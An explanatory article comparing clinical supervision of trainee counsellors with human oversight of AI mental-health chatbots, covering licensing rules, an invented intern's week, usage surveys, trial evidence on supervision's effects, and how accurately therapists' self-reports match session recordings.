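# What clinical supervision teaches about human oversight of AI counselling

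## What is clinical supervision, and why compare it with oversight of AI counselling?

In clinical supervision, a senior practitioner regularly reviews a counsellor's work with clients, checks its quality, and teaches and supports the counsellor. The counsellor, called the supervisee, is often a trainee who is not yet allowed to practise alone. Training programmes in many countries require supervision, and licensing boards check how many hours of it counsellors have completed before letting them work independently. AI counselling, meaning conversation with an AI system about distress or mental health, has spread mostly without any such supervision.

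The popular American definition, by the textbook authors Bernard and Goodyear, describes supervision as a senior member of a profession working with a junior one over time, in a relationship that is hierarchical and involves evaluation. Milne and Watkins (2014) quote it at length in *Defining and Understanding Clinical Supervision*, but complain that it is vague about what the work involves. Milne's own definition, which a review of 24 empirical studies broadly supported, specifies the methods: corrective feedback on performance, teaching, and setting goals together. It also separates supervision from mentoring and therapy, because supervision is obligatory and involves evaluation.

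California law also makes control part of supervision. The counselling law reprinted from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Statutes and Regulations* (2026) defines supervision as "responsibility for, and control of" the quality of the supervisee's services, and does not count consultation or discussion among peers. By that standard, reading a counsellor's transcripts and commenting on them is not supervision if the reader cannot change what happens to the client.

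Supervision has three main functions, according to the review *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy* (2025): quality control, maintaining and developing professional competence, and helping the counsellor to practise effectively. Quality control includes gatekeeping, since a supervisor can stop an unsuitable trainee from entering the profession. Many British writers use older names for the functions (normative, formative and restorative), which do not match the review's list exactly, because "restorative" refers to helping the counsellor cope with the emotional load of the work, which is narrower than helping them practise effectively. Under either set of names, one supervisor performs all three functions, so trainees take their doubts and mistakes to the same person who grades them.

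The American Psychological Association's *APA Guidelines for Clinical Supervision in Health Service Psychology* (2025) treat supervision as a separate competence that needs its own training, so being a good therapist does not by itself qualify someone to supervise.

### One trainee's week

In the United States, the accrediting body CACREP sets rules for counselling degrees. Under CACREP's *Section 4*, students first complete a practicum of at least 100 hours, 40 of them with real clients, and then a 600-hour internship with at least 240 client hours. Imagine an intern, Dana, who spreads the internship over 30 weeks. That makes 20 hours a week, eight of them with clients. (Dana is invented, and so are the clients.)

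On Monday and Tuesday Dana sees five clients for an hour each. After every session she writes a progress note covering what the client reported, what she tried, any sign of risk, and the plan for next time. One client has agreed in writing to be recorded, and Dana saves that recording to the clinic's secure drive.

Dana has her supervision hour on Wednesday. CACREP requires an average of one hour a week, either alone with the supervisor or with one other student. Dana goes through her clients from memory and notes, spending a few minutes on each. Then she plays ten minutes of the recording, chosen because she had felt stuck there. The supervisor stops the video where the client mentions his brother and Dana changes the subject. They talk about why she did it and rehearse a different reply. Later that day Dana joins other interns for group supervision, which averages an hour and a half a week.

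On Thursday a client tells Dana that he has been thinking of killing himself and has the means at home. This cannot wait until next Wednesday, and Dana already knows whom to call because CACREP requires every written supervision agreement to include emergency procedures. The supervisor asks what the client has said about intent and timing, then joins the session by phone. The three then decide who will make the home safe tonight and when Dana will next see the client. If the client had been unable to agree to any of this, the supervisor would have arranged an emergency assessment. Dana writes a note, which the supervisor reads before going home.

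The supervisor has now spent about an hour and a half on Dana's cases and has watched ten minutes of one ordinary session. Nearly everything else the supervisor knows about them came through Dana. The emergency call depended on Dana recognising the danger and on someone with authority answering while the client was still there.

Dana's schedule is fairly close to what researchers have studied. Across the 32 studies in *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*, supervisees in the active conditions received, on average, about nine sessions of just over 70 minutes each during about 13 weeks, though these figures varied very widely.

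### What a supervisor can see

The most common source of information is the counsellor's own verbal report, which is what Dana relied on. It takes no extra work to produce, but it contains only what the counsellor noticed, remembered and chose to mention. Written notes last longer and can be checked against each other, but the counsellor writes those too. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences lists reviewing progress notes and other treatment records among a supervisor's duties, to the extent the supervisor thinks appropriate.

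Recordings and live observation let the supervisor judge the session directly. In California, both require the client's written consent. Some programmes require supervisors to use at least one of these methods. George Mason University's *Clinical Psychology Doctoral Externships and Undergraduate Internships* requires supervisors to base part of every evaluation on direct observation, even at placement sites with a policy against recording. The supervisor can sit in the room, watch through a one-way mirror or a live video stream, or review an audio or video recording.

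Supervisors can review a recording only after the session, but in live supervision they watch the session as it happens and can guide the counsellor or step in. In one version, called bug-in-the-eye, the supervisor writes prompts that appear on a screen only the therapist can see.

The remaining source is the client, who can fill in satisfaction forms, or short symptom questionnaires at regular intervals. Routine outcome monitoring uses the symptom scores to flag clients who are doing worse than expected. A questionnaire does not depend on the counsellor's account, but it may show that something is wrong without showing what happened in the session.

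A supervisor of human trainees has to arrange for a record of the session, whereas a typed conversation with an AI system is already a verbatim record for as long as somebody keeps it. With chatbots, the shortage is of qualified people with the time and permission to read the record.

### Hours before a licence

According to Justia's *2021 California Code* (2021), a professional clinical counsellor in California needs 3,000 hours of supervised experience after the degree to be licensed. These must be spread over at least 104 weeks, with at least 1,750 hours spent counselling clients. Careers in Psychology's *How to Become a Licensed Counselor in California* (2026) gives the same figures and also lists a minimum of 104 hours of supervision, at least half of it one-to-one.

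A counsellor who finishes in the minimum two years sees clients for almost 17 hours a week. *California Business and Professions Code Section 4999.46*, in the wording on Public.Law that took effect in 2016, requires a second hour with the supervisor in any week with more than ten hours of face-to-face therapy. The counsellor therefore gets roughly one hour of supervision for every eight with clients, about the same as Dana's individual supervision. Trainees in family therapy get more. *Supervised Experience*, from the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists (CAMFT), describes one unit of supervision for every five hours of therapy, where a unit is one individual hour or two group hours.

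To qualify, supervisors must have held a licence for at least two of the previous five years and have trained in supervision. They may not be the supervisee's relative or former therapist.

Supervision after licensing varies. The Psychological Society of Ireland (2024) expects psychologists to attend supervision throughout their careers. In the United States, the psychologist Robert Levenson writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* that a second check on a therapist's work is rare once formal training ends. In at least some places, then, trainees' sessions get far closer scrutiny than those of most practising therapists, so comparisons with AI counselling should not assume that human therapists are always observed.

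### AI counselling and the people who use it

Some AI systems are built specifically for mental health support, such as Therabot, a chatbot that researchers have tested in a clinical trial. People also bring their troubles to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which are far better known. A smaller group of tools works alongside a human therapist. In another chapter of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz gives the example of a chatbot that talks with clients between sessions and flags excerpts or writes summaries for the therapist. Horvitz places all of these systems on a continuum, from self-help agents that people use alone to decision-support software inside a clinic. He proposes sorting them by how autonomous they are, how much clinical oversight they have and from whom, and how far they adapt to each user.

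Estimates of how many people use AI this way depend heavily on the question asked. The health-policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026, and 16% said they had sought mental health information or advice from AI in the past year, including 28% of those aged 18 to 29 and 30% of uninsured adults. These figures include people who only looked up symptoms. When KFF asked about talking through personal concerns with AI as with a companion, the figure was 9% of adults.

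That is close to what the Pew Research Center found in February 2026 in a survey of 5,119 adults. Pew's overall figure for emotional support was 10%, according to The Next Web (2026). *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of 20% for adults under 30 and 2% for those 65 and over. If counselling means a conversation about one's own distress, one American adult in ten is a better estimate than one in six.

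The numbers are higher among young people, and they are rising. According to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, or about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received counselling from a professional. The survey took place in November 2025, so these figures are a year old.

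In England, by contrast, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents in a survey had turned to chatbots for mental health support, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people. English and American teenagers are unlikely to differ sixfold, and some of the gap probably comes from differences in question wording and respondents' ages.

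*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who already used generative AI. Nearly a third of them had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among those in severe psychological distress, almost half had done so, and these are the clients a supervisor would want to know about.

### Who sees the conversations

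Usually no clinician oversees AI counselling. When a person talks to a general-purpose chatbot about panic attacks, the company may run checks on its own systems, but nobody with clinical training is following the case. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume compares this arrangement to over-the-counter medicine, except that many of these AI products have reached the public without formal approval or rigorous testing.

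Often nobody else in the person's life knows either. In the RAND survey, 63% of the young people who used chatbots for this purpose had told no one, though about 43% did it at least monthly. In the KFF poll, only 42% of the adults who had used AI for mental health later followed up with a mental health professional.

The exceptions are settings where somebody has planned for oversight. Therabot's trial had human monitoring. A between-session tool of the kind Horvitz describes shows the therapist excerpts or a summary, but not the full transcript.

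### What the comparison is for

Debates about AI in mental health care often ask whether there must be a "human in the loop", and the contributors to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume disagree. Arthur Kleinman says there must always be one. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers behind Therabot, says a human is needed for now because no generative AI is ready to treat people on its own, but allows that the loop can take different forms. Hank Greely would require a human unless developers could show that care without one was at least as good. Daniel Barron would decide task by task whether a human is needed.

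All of these positions leave many details of oversight open. A human in the loop might read every message before the user sees it, or skim a weekly summary. They might be able to telephone the user, or have no way to find out who the user is. Clinical supervision is a sensible place to look for designs because the field has had to settle such details for people who see clients before they are ready to work alone: what the supervisor reviews, how soon, who takes the call in an emergency, and when the checking can be reduced.

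It does not make the designs right for AI. Dana's supervision works partly because she remembers last Wednesday's correction and can tell when a case is beyond her skills, and an AI counsellor may do neither reliably. The evidence for supervision is also weaker than its standing in the profession suggests, with a pooled effect on clients' symptoms that is small and statistically uncertain. So each part of the practice (the verbal report, the recording, live observation, the gradual loosening of oversight, the named person responsible for the work) needs its own argument for being applied to AI. Evidence that a part helps human trainees and their clients is a reason to try it with an AI system, but it would still need to be tested on AI systems to show that it works there.

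## Does supervision make therapy better for clients?

Supervision probably makes therapy a little better for clients, though the trials so far don't rule out its having no effect. Most research on supervision has focused on trainees or their relationships with supervisors, and much less has followed clients. In *Empirical research in clinical supervision*, Kühne, Maas and colleagues (2019) searched for empirical studies of any design and found only 15, several of which had no comparison group.

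### The pooled trials

In November 2025, Bianca Schreyer and four colleagues published the first attempt to pool intervention trials of supervision, *The effects of clinical supervision on supervisees and patient outcomes in psychotherapy*. Of the 32 studies they reviewed, 21 had a control group and 16 were randomised. They could combine data from only 13, on three outcomes: therapists' competence, clients' symptoms, and the therapeutic alliance (the bond between client and therapist, and their agreement on goals and tasks).

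Different trials use different questionnaires, so the reviewers converted every result into a common unit called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by how widely individual scores typically spread:

*g* = *J* × (average with supervision − average in the comparison group) ÷ pooled standard deviation

*J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.24 means that the clients of supervised therapists finish 2.4 points lower on average. Lower symptom scores are better, so a negative *g* favours supervision for symptoms, while a positive *g* favours it for competence and alliance. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

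The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Each is roughly the range of average effects that fit the data. If the range includes zero, the result is not statistically significant, and supervision may have made no difference.

| Outcome | All comparisons | Against no supervision | Against another form of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.47 (−0.14 to 1.07) | 0.95 (0.14 to 1.76) | 0.12 (−0.54 to 0.78) |
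| Alliance | 0.52 (−0.24 to 1.27) | 1.12 (0.21 to 2.03) | 0.05 (−0.76 to 0.85) |
| Symptoms | −0.24 (−0.48 to 0.00) | −0.28 (−0.62 to 0.07) | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.33) |

The published table has the last two intervals for symptoms in the opposite order, almost certainly by mistake. An interval of this kind should be centred on its estimate. The midpoint of −0.62 and 0.07 is about −0.28, and the midpoint of −0.54 and 0.33 is about −0.11, so each interval fits the row where it appears here. The article's text gives another version. Schreyer, Leithner and colleagues (2026), in *Correction*, fixed a reference and a missing name but did not change these numbers. Both intervals include zero, so the swap does not affect the conclusion.

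The first column of results mixes the question of whether supervision helps with the question of whether one kind helps more than another. Many of the trials compared two kinds of supervision that were nearly the same, such as bug-in-the-eye prompting and a later review of the video. Therapists in both groups had a supervisor, so we would expect a difference near zero even if supervision works well. The comparison with no supervision is the relevant one for deciding whether to have supervision at all.

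There the effects on competence and alliance are large, but they rest on three and four comparisons respectively, and the intervals run from almost no effect to sizes rarely seen in psychology. The measure of competence was also loose, since Schreyer and colleagues had to combine skills with knowledge and accept some self-ratings. When they dropped the trials with fewer than three supervision sessions, the overall effect on competence rose to 0.74 (0.20 to 1.29). One or two sessions may be too few to teach much, which would explain the rise, but only four comparisons remained.

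Seven trials provided nine comparisons for symptoms. If −0.24 is right, the average client of a supervised therapist ends up better off than about 59% of clients in the comparison group, where 50% would mean no benefit. That improvement would be worthwhile, especially since most training programmes already pay for supervision. But Schreyer and colleagues rated the certainty of all three results as "very low" on GRADE, a standard scale for grading medical evidence, so the true effect could easily be quite different. Only three of the 16 randomised trials had a low risk of bias. The results also varied more than chance would explain, and there were too few trials to check whether disappointing ones had gone unpublished.

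It is also unclear how supervision would help clients. It could do so by making therapists more skilful, but the evidence linking skill to better results is weak. A meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues, discussed by Schreyer and colleagues, found that clients' outcomes had almost no relation to therapists' competence or adherence (whether they used the prescribed methods). A smaller meta-analysis found a weak link for competence and none for adherence. In a trial of supervision in motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change habits such as drug use, therapists who received special supervision gained more skill than those who received ordinary supervision. According to Kühne and colleagues, however, the two groups' clients did not differ significantly in substance use or in how many stayed in treatment. Better ratings for a counsellor, human or AI, are therefore weak evidence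 that clients are better off.

### Trials that withheld supervision

The best-known study comparing supervision with no supervision is *Clinical supervision* (Bambling, King and colleagues, 2006), on brief treatment for major depression. Kühne and colleagues list 103 clients in three groups. In one group, 34 clients saw therapists whose supervision concentrated on what was happening between client and therapist. Another 31 saw therapists who had supervision in specific skills for building the alliance, and the remaining 38 saw therapists who had no supervision.

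Depression fell and the alliance improved in all three groups. Clients of the supervised therapists were more satisfied and less likely to drop out, and the trial is one of the few that reviewers cite as showing an effect of supervision on symptoms. However, the groups already differed after the first session of therapy. Weekly case review is unlikely to explain such an early difference, because there was little to review yet. Discussing the case before the client arrived could explain it, and so could therapists taking more care because they knew someone would ask about the session. Either would be a benefit of having a supervisor, but neither depends on the supervisor catching and correcting mistakes, which is what people usually mean when they propose human oversight of an AI.

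The evidence on this question depends heavily on Bambling's trial. The psychologist C. Edward Watkins reviewed 18 studies of supervision and client outcomes in 2011 and considered only three interpretable, according to *Beyond the "Acid Test"* (Milne, 2014). Bambling's was one, another reported fewer psychotic symptoms, and the third measured satisfaction and quality of care.

Later results have been less encouraging. Monson and colleagues tested forms of case consultation for therapists learning a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. Consultation that included listening to session recordings had almost no effect on clients' symptoms compared with no consultation. According to Schreyer and colleagues, Monson's team suggested that the listening had taken time away from discussing cases.

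Andersson, Käll and colleagues (2023), in *Free choice of treatment content, support on demand and supervision*, studied 197 people with depression who took a ten-week course of cognitive behavioural therapy on the internet, with support from a clinician. They randomised which clients each therapist would discuss in supervision, rather than which therapists had a supervisor. On most measures, the clients who were discussed did not improve significantly more than the others.

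This is weaker evidence against supervision than it seems, because advice about one client can help the next. Suppose a therapist asks about a client who keeps skipping the exercises, and the supervisor suggests making them shorter. The therapist will probably do the same for a client nobody has discussed. Both clients benefit, and the trial records no difference between them. Andersson and colleagues make this point themselves and conclude that the role of supervision is not yet clear. Their result does count against the idea that a client gains much from having their own case discussed, beyond what the therapist learns from discussing other clients' cases.

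Whether this spillover happens with an AI system depends on how the system is built. A reviewer's correction to one conversation doesn't help the next user unless someone changes the model or its instructions. That change may give every user the new behaviour at once, including people for whom it is wrong.

The trial also let therapists take acute cases to supervision, whichever group the client was in. That was the decent thing to do, but it means we cannot learn from the trial how supervision affects clients in danger.

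### Do some supervisors get better results than others?

Other researchers have used clinic records. Tony Rousmaniere and colleagues analysed five years of records from a private non-profit mental health centre, covering 6,521 clients, 175 trainee therapists and 23 supervisors. Differences between supervisors accounted for less than 1% of the variation in clients' outcomes, and a supervisor's degree and experience made little difference either. Whipple, Hoyt and colleagues (2020), in *Supervisor Variance in Psychotherapy Outcome in Routine Practice*, repeated the analysis at a university counselling centre with 3,030 clients, 80 therapists and 39 supervisors, and again found less than 1%.

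It is easy to read this as a finding that supervision achieves nothing. In the interview *Daryl Chow on Reigniting Clinical Supervision*, Chow cites the figure as the share of client outcome accounted for by supervision, "which means not much, right?" Whipple and colleagues also describe it as the variance attributable to supervision. But both studies measured differences between supervisors. The statistical model splits each client's result into parts:

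client's outcome = overall average + supervisor's part + therapist's part + everything else

The figure of less than 1% is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between supervisors. If every supervisor reduced every client's distress by five points, that share would be zero because the supervisors would not differ, yet removing supervision would leave every client five points worse off. Detecting that benefit requires a comparison with clients whose therapists had no supervisor, and neither study included any.

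One per cent of the variance also matters more than it sounds. Variance is measured in squared units, so a 1% share means that the standard deviation of supervisors' results is one tenth that of clients' outcomes. A supervisor one standard deviation better than average and another one standard deviation worse would differ by 0.2 on the same scale as *g*, which is not far below the pooled effect of supervision on symptoms. Both studies found less than 1%, so 0.2 is an upper limit.

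For comparison, *The variability of client, therapist and clinic in psychotherapy outcomes*, a study of 156,258 clients, attributes 5.21% of the variance to therapists and 1.13% to clinics. By the same arithmetic, a good and a poor therapist differ by about 0.46. Outcomes depend more on the therapist than on the supervisor, as expected if supervisors affect clients only through therapists.

The clinic studies do count against the narrower belief that a better or more experienced supervisor will noticeably help a trainee's clients. Seniority among human supervisors has shown little connection with how clients fare. This is a reason not to rely on reviewers' credentials in AI counselling, such as when a company advertises that licensed psychologists oversee its chatbot.

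### How good is ordinary supervision?

Supervisors might all get similar results because most of them supervise poorly. Surveys of supervisees give this some support. In *Inadequate and Harmful Clinical Supervision*, Ellis and colleagues (2014) drew up ten criteria for minimally adequate supervision, had 34 experts rate descriptions of bad practice, and then asked 363 supervisees about the supervision they had received. By these standards, 93.0% were currently receiving inadequate supervision and 35.3% harmful supervision, and over half had received harmful supervision at some point.

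The 93% figure depends as much on the standard as on the supervisors. A checklist that nearly everybody fails does not separate a supervisor who is careless with paperwork from one who ignores a trainee's clients. The figure for harm is more worrying. According to Milne's account of an earlier summary, a third of 363 surveyed supervisees, apparently the same group, thought the inadequate supervision they received had harmed their clients. That is the supervisees' opinion, and nobody checked it against the clients' records.

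Cook and Ellis (2021) surveyed 310 counsellors in 16 US jurisdictions who had finished their degrees and were under supervision for a licence. They classed 77.7% as receiving inadequate supervision and 30% as receiving harmful supervision. The harmful share rose to 62.3% under a rule that gave more weight to protecting the supervisee, so the estimate depends heavily on the rule used. Supervisees often did not recognise bad supervision, so their satisfaction is a poor measure of its quality. Inadequate supervision was less common where supervisor and supervisee had a written contract, although this may simply be because conscientious supervisors are more likely to write one.

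These surveys are hard to reconcile with the clinic records. Supervisees' experiences vary widely, according to *Supervisees' Perspectives of Inadequate, Harmful, and Exceptional Clinical Supervision*, yet in the clinic records clients' results barely vary from one supervisor to the next. Perhaps therapists shield their clients from a bad supervisor, or get their advice from colleagues instead. Perhaps the same supervisor is excellent with one trainee and dreadful with another, and the differences average out. The supervision in those two clinics may also have been unusually even. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to rate the supervision itself and follow the same therapists' clients, which nobody has done.

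The surveys also affect how to interpret trials with disappointing results. Milne points out that many supervisors have never trained for the role, and that a study should check whether the supervision it is testing took place as intended. Without that check, a null result may mean either that good supervision does not help clients or that their therapists never received it. Oversight of AI has the same problem, because an organisation can record a conversation as reviewed when the reviewer clicked past it in four seconds.

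### The "acid test"

In 1997 the supervision researchers Michael Ellis and Nicholas Ladany wrote that many people considered client outcome the "acid test" of supervision. Researchers have used the phrase and argued over it ever since.

*Outcomes Framework for Supervision*, published by the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy, argues that supervision should be judged by whether clients improve. Fishman, Sparks and Kadieva complain that supervisors pass on the techniques they learned from their own supervisors, as in a guild, without checking the results. They want therapist and supervisor to agree on measurable goals for each client and review them at every meeting. Their example is Mia, a 16-year-old with anorexia who had fled violence at home. The team tracked her weight and the number of home visits that passed without incident, and set a target of 10% improvement in four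 weeks.

Tracking progress like this is sensible because it would help a supervisor see early that a case was going badly. But the paper also treats Mia's weight gain as a sign that both the therapy and the supervision were effective, and one client's progress cannot show that. She might have gained the weight with the same therapist and no supervisor, or because she had moved to a refuge.

Milne thinks that the test has done harm by making other results of supervision seem unimportant. Supervision can help clients only if the supervisor supervises competently, the therapist learns something and uses it with clients, and the treatment itself is capable of helping. If symptoms do not change, a study that measured only symptoms cannot show which of these steps failed. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a good outcome of therapy. Milne cites Wampold and Holloway, who argued that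 the change that matters is change in all of a therapist's clients, present and future. A trainee who learns slowly this year may treat hundreds of people over a career, and a trial lasting a few months would miss any benefit to those later clients.

These are good reasons to measure more than symptoms, but not to stop asking whether clients benefit, since a training method that never helped any client, now or later, would be hard to defend. Milne's argument is stronger on safety. He puts "do no harm" ahead of effectiveness, and cites a review of clinical trials in which about 35% of clients did not benefit from therapy and 5–10% got worse. Preventing harm is also a client outcome, but an average symptom score is a poor way to detect it.

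### Supervision as a safety check

A trial that compares average outcomes could easily miss a fall in the number of clients who get worse. Suppose that 8% of clients get worse in therapy, that supervision would halve this to 4%, and that each client who is spared ends up a full standard deviation better off than they would have been. The average across all clients would then improve by 0.04 standard deviations. A trial would need nearly 10,000 clients in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting so small a change, but all the studies that Schreyer and colleagues reviewed reported on 2,282 patients in total. A trial that counted the clients who got worse would need about 550 in each group. In practice it would need more, because clients of the same therapist tend to have similar results, and many more for rare events such as suicide attempts.

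No trial has shown whether supervision prevents a good deal of serious harm or very little, because researchers have hardly looked. Kühne and colleagues listed the negative effects recorded in each of the 19 publications they reviewed. Only two entries concern harm to clients. One team assessed the risk of self-harm, and another logged 27 adverse events and judged them unrelated to the study. Three more entries mention discomforts such as stress or divided attention.

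The study that assessed self-harm also comes closest in that review to testing supervision as a warning system. Davidson and colleagues gave clients' questionnaire scores to both therapist and supervisor, with an alert when a client was getting worse. In the comparison group, only the therapist received the scores, without alerts. Clients in the comparison group ended up less distressed. This doesn't show that alerts do harm, because the study had only 41 clients, many clients and therapists dropped out, and the comparison group had more sessions. But it also doesn't support the assumption that telling a supervisor about a deteriorating client is enough to help the client.

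There is still a reasonable case for supervising trainees on grounds of safety. When Dana had a suicidal client, she could call somebody with more experience and authority. We don't need a trial to see why a beginner should have that help. How often such a call changes what happens to the client is a separate question, as is whether an hour's discussion every Wednesday adds any safety beyond being able to call.

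The case for human oversight of AI counselling likewise has to rest on safety, and it still needs testing. A clinician who reads a chatbot's conversations might catch dangerous replies and emergencies the chatbot missed, but studies would have to check whether this happens. The supervision trials don't justify claiming that this oversight will make users less depressed, because they barely support the claim that supervising human therapists does so for their clients.

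The effect of supervision on clients would be easier to test with chatbots than with trainees. Researchers can hardly take supervisors away from trainees who are seeing suicidal clients. Most AI counselling has no clinician watching, so a company could add human review for a randomly chosen share of its users without taking any protection from the rest. A large service would have enough users to count rare harms, if it could find out what happened to people after they closed the chat.

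## Can a supervisor trust the counsellor's own account, or must sessions be recorded?

A counsellor's own account is fairly reliable about what sort of session it was, but not about the details. When researchers compare therapists' reports with recordings of the same sessions, the therapists usually report using more of the prescribed methods than trained observers find. Supervisees also withhold things from their supervisors, including mistakes that could affect a client. So a supervisor who needs to know what happened in sessions needs recordings of at least some of them. It is much less clear that reviewing recordings makes therapists more skilful, and there is hardly any evidence that it helps their clients.

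### What therapists report and what observers find

The usual way to test a therapist's account is to have the therapist rate, after the session, how much they used each technique on a questionnaire. Observers then rate the recording on the same questionnaire. *Therapist self-report reliability and accuracy in individual vs. conjoint systemic family therapy* (Marino, Porter and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 165 sessions that 18 therapists recorded with teenage clients at a New York clinic between 2007 and 2012. Systemic family therapy treats a young person's difficulties as part of how the family gets on, and a therapist can practise it with several relatives together or with one person alone.

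The questionnaire covered seven techniques, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 4 (extensively). Two observers scored each recording, and the researchers averaged their scores.

| Technique | Therapists' average | Observers' average | Difference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring underlying family themes, such as trust or loyalty | 2.66 | 1.70 | +0.96 | 0.31 |
| Explaining normal teenage development | 2.34 | 1.54 | +0.80 | 0.30 |
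| Preparing someone for a family session | 1.76 | 1.20 | +0.56 | 0.26 |
| Parental monitoring and family rules | 2.55 | 2.32 | +0.23 (not significant) | 0.72 |
| Helping one family member to change | 1.51 | 1.75 | −0.24 | 0.47 |
| Family communication and attachment | 2.62 | 3.21 | −0.59 | 0.53 |
| All techniques together | 2.21 | 1.96 | +0.25 (not significant) | 0.76 |

The last column gives the intraclass correlation, which measures how well therapists and observers agreed from session to session. It is 1 when both give every session the same score, and close to 0 when the therapist's score doesn't help predict the observers'. Marino and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor and 0.75 or more as excellent. The table omits the seventh technique, coaching relatives while they talk to each other, because it is possible only with the family present. Therapists scored themselves slightly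 lower on it than the observers did, but the difference could be due to chance.

Therapists' accounts look accurate when judged by the total score, partly because therapists overstated some techniques and understated others, so some of the errors cancelled out. But a supervisor rarely needs the total. She is more likely to need to know whether the therapist prepared a boy for next week's meeting with his father, and on that item the two sets of scores were only weakly related, with agreement of just 0.10 in one-to-one sessions.

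Therapists overstated their work most on techniques they can carry out largely in their own heads. A therapist can spend an hour thinking about loyalty in a family without saying anything an observer would score. Therapists understated their work on communication and attachment, the technique observers found most often, perhaps because in family therapy it feels like the background to everything else. Marino and colleagues suggest both explanations. They also conclude that therapists report more accurately when the family is in the room. This is clearly right for some techniques. Therapists overstated preparation for family sessions by 0.80 points when they saw one person and by 0.19 when they saw several. On the total, though, they overstated by 0.28 points in one setting and 0.18 in the other. This difference looks bigger than it is because only one of the two figures is statistically significant.

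Some of the disagreement may come from the observers, who were students and recent graduates new to this kind of rating and may have missed subtle interventions. But the therapists were volunteers who had three hours of training on the questionnaire and chose which sessions to submit, so a tired counsellor summarising eight clients from memory is unlikely to report more accurately than they did.

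### Cheaper substitutes for a recording

Listening to sessions takes a lot of time, so researchers in Philadelphia looked for something cheaper that would be nearly as accurate. Beidas, Maclean and colleagues (2016), in *A randomized trial to identify accurate and cost-effective fidelity measurement methods*, set out the plan for a trial called Project FACTS. The therapists were treating young people with cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on habits of thinking and behaviour. The researchers recorded each therapist with up to three clients and randomly assigned the therapist to one of three other ways of describing the same sessions:

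- **Self-report.** The therapist filled in a questionnaire within 48 hours. The researchers defined every technique on it and gave half an hour of training, to be fair to the method.
- **Chart-stimulated recall.** Within a week, an interviewer asked the therapist to talk through the session with the client's file to hand, then asked about techniques the therapist had not mentioned. The method comes from medicine.
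- **Role-play.** Also within a week, the therapist acted out how they had used each technique. One meeting of an hour covered all three sessions.

In *A Randomized Trial to Identify Accurate Measurement Methods for Adherence*, Becker-Haimes, Marcus and colleagues compared a questionnaire, an interview and a role-play with session recordings, in a sample of 126 clinicians and 288 clients. The questionnaire and the interview both overstated adherence, while the role-play scores did not differ significantly from the recordings on any of the three measures. This surprised the trial's planners, who had expected the interview to be the most accurate. Perhaps the client's file did little to improve the interview because the therapist had written that too. The role-play may also have helped because it is easier to say "I challenged his belief that everyone hates him" than to show how.

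The researchers used a strict threshold for significance (0.01 instead of the usual 0.05), which made them more likely to miss a real difference between role-play and recording. The interview scores did not differ significantly from the role-play scores either. Role-play also cannot show how the client reacted, which is often what a supervisor most needs to see. Still, it is an easy check that a supervisor can use when a client refuses to be recorded.

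In *Should We Use Clinician Self-Report to Tailor Implementation Strategies?*, Schriger, Marcus and colleagues (2024) examined 100 sessions from 36 clinicians in the same trial's questionnaire group, so their figures are not independent confirmation. Out of 12 CBT techniques, the median clinician reported using seven in a session, while observers found a median of three.

Schriger and colleagues found that therapists' exaggeration grew with experience, so a supervisor could not simply discount every report by the same amount. Each extra year of experience went with 0.12 more techniques in the clinicians' own reports but 0.05 fewer in the observers' ratings. On those figures, the gap between report and recording widens by about 1.7 techniques for every ten years in the job. Using fewer techniques is not necessarily worse therapy, since a good session may concentrate on just one. But a supervisor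 who trusted the senior staff's reports and checked only the beginners' would be checking the more accurate reports, at least in this sample of 36.

Asking clients does not solve the problem. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, patients rated their therapists' adherence at an average of 3.37 per item, while therapists rated their own at 2.70. Observers gave 2.13, though they rated a single session rather than the whole treatment. The patients' and therapists' ratings of the same treatments did not agree at all. Most clients have no reason to know what the treatment should contain, even though they know better than anybody whether they feel understood.

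### What supervisees leave out

Overstating a technique can be an honest mistake, but nondisclosure, when a supervisee withholds relevant information from a supervisor, is often deliberate. *Contributory Factors to Self-Disclosure in Clinical Supervision* (Apostol, Turner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1996 survey by Ladany and colleagues in which about 44% of trainees had withheld information about clinical mistakes, such as forgetting to follow up a referral or not doing a required full risk assessment. Respondents recalled about eight instances of withholding over an average of 15 supervision sessions. In a later survey by Mehr and colleagues, 84.3% of supervisees had withheld something. These figures are also self-reported, and people who hide a mistake from a supervisor may not be fully open with a researcher.

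To find out why supervisees stay silent, Apostol and colleagues combined eight qualitative studies, covering 180 participants in total. Supervisees described shame and fear of a bad evaluation. They also considered how their supervisor was likely to react and whether speaking up would do any good, and said less when they expected a bad reaction or no benefit. They told less to supervisors who were rigid, seemed to know everything or never mentioned their own difficulties, and to supervisors who were also their line managers. Sometimes the obstacle was their own feelings about the client, which can be embarrassing to describe. Interview studies like these can show what reasons people give, but not how much each one matters.

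Dana, the hypothetical intern, changed the subject when a client mentioned his brother. Without a video, she might have told her supervisor that they "didn't get to family history this week". That would have been true, and the supervisor would have had no reason to ask more. A recording lets the supervisor notice the moment without Dana raising it, but only if someone plays that part of the session. If supervisees always choose the extract, they can still leave out such moments, as they can when they describe the session themselves.

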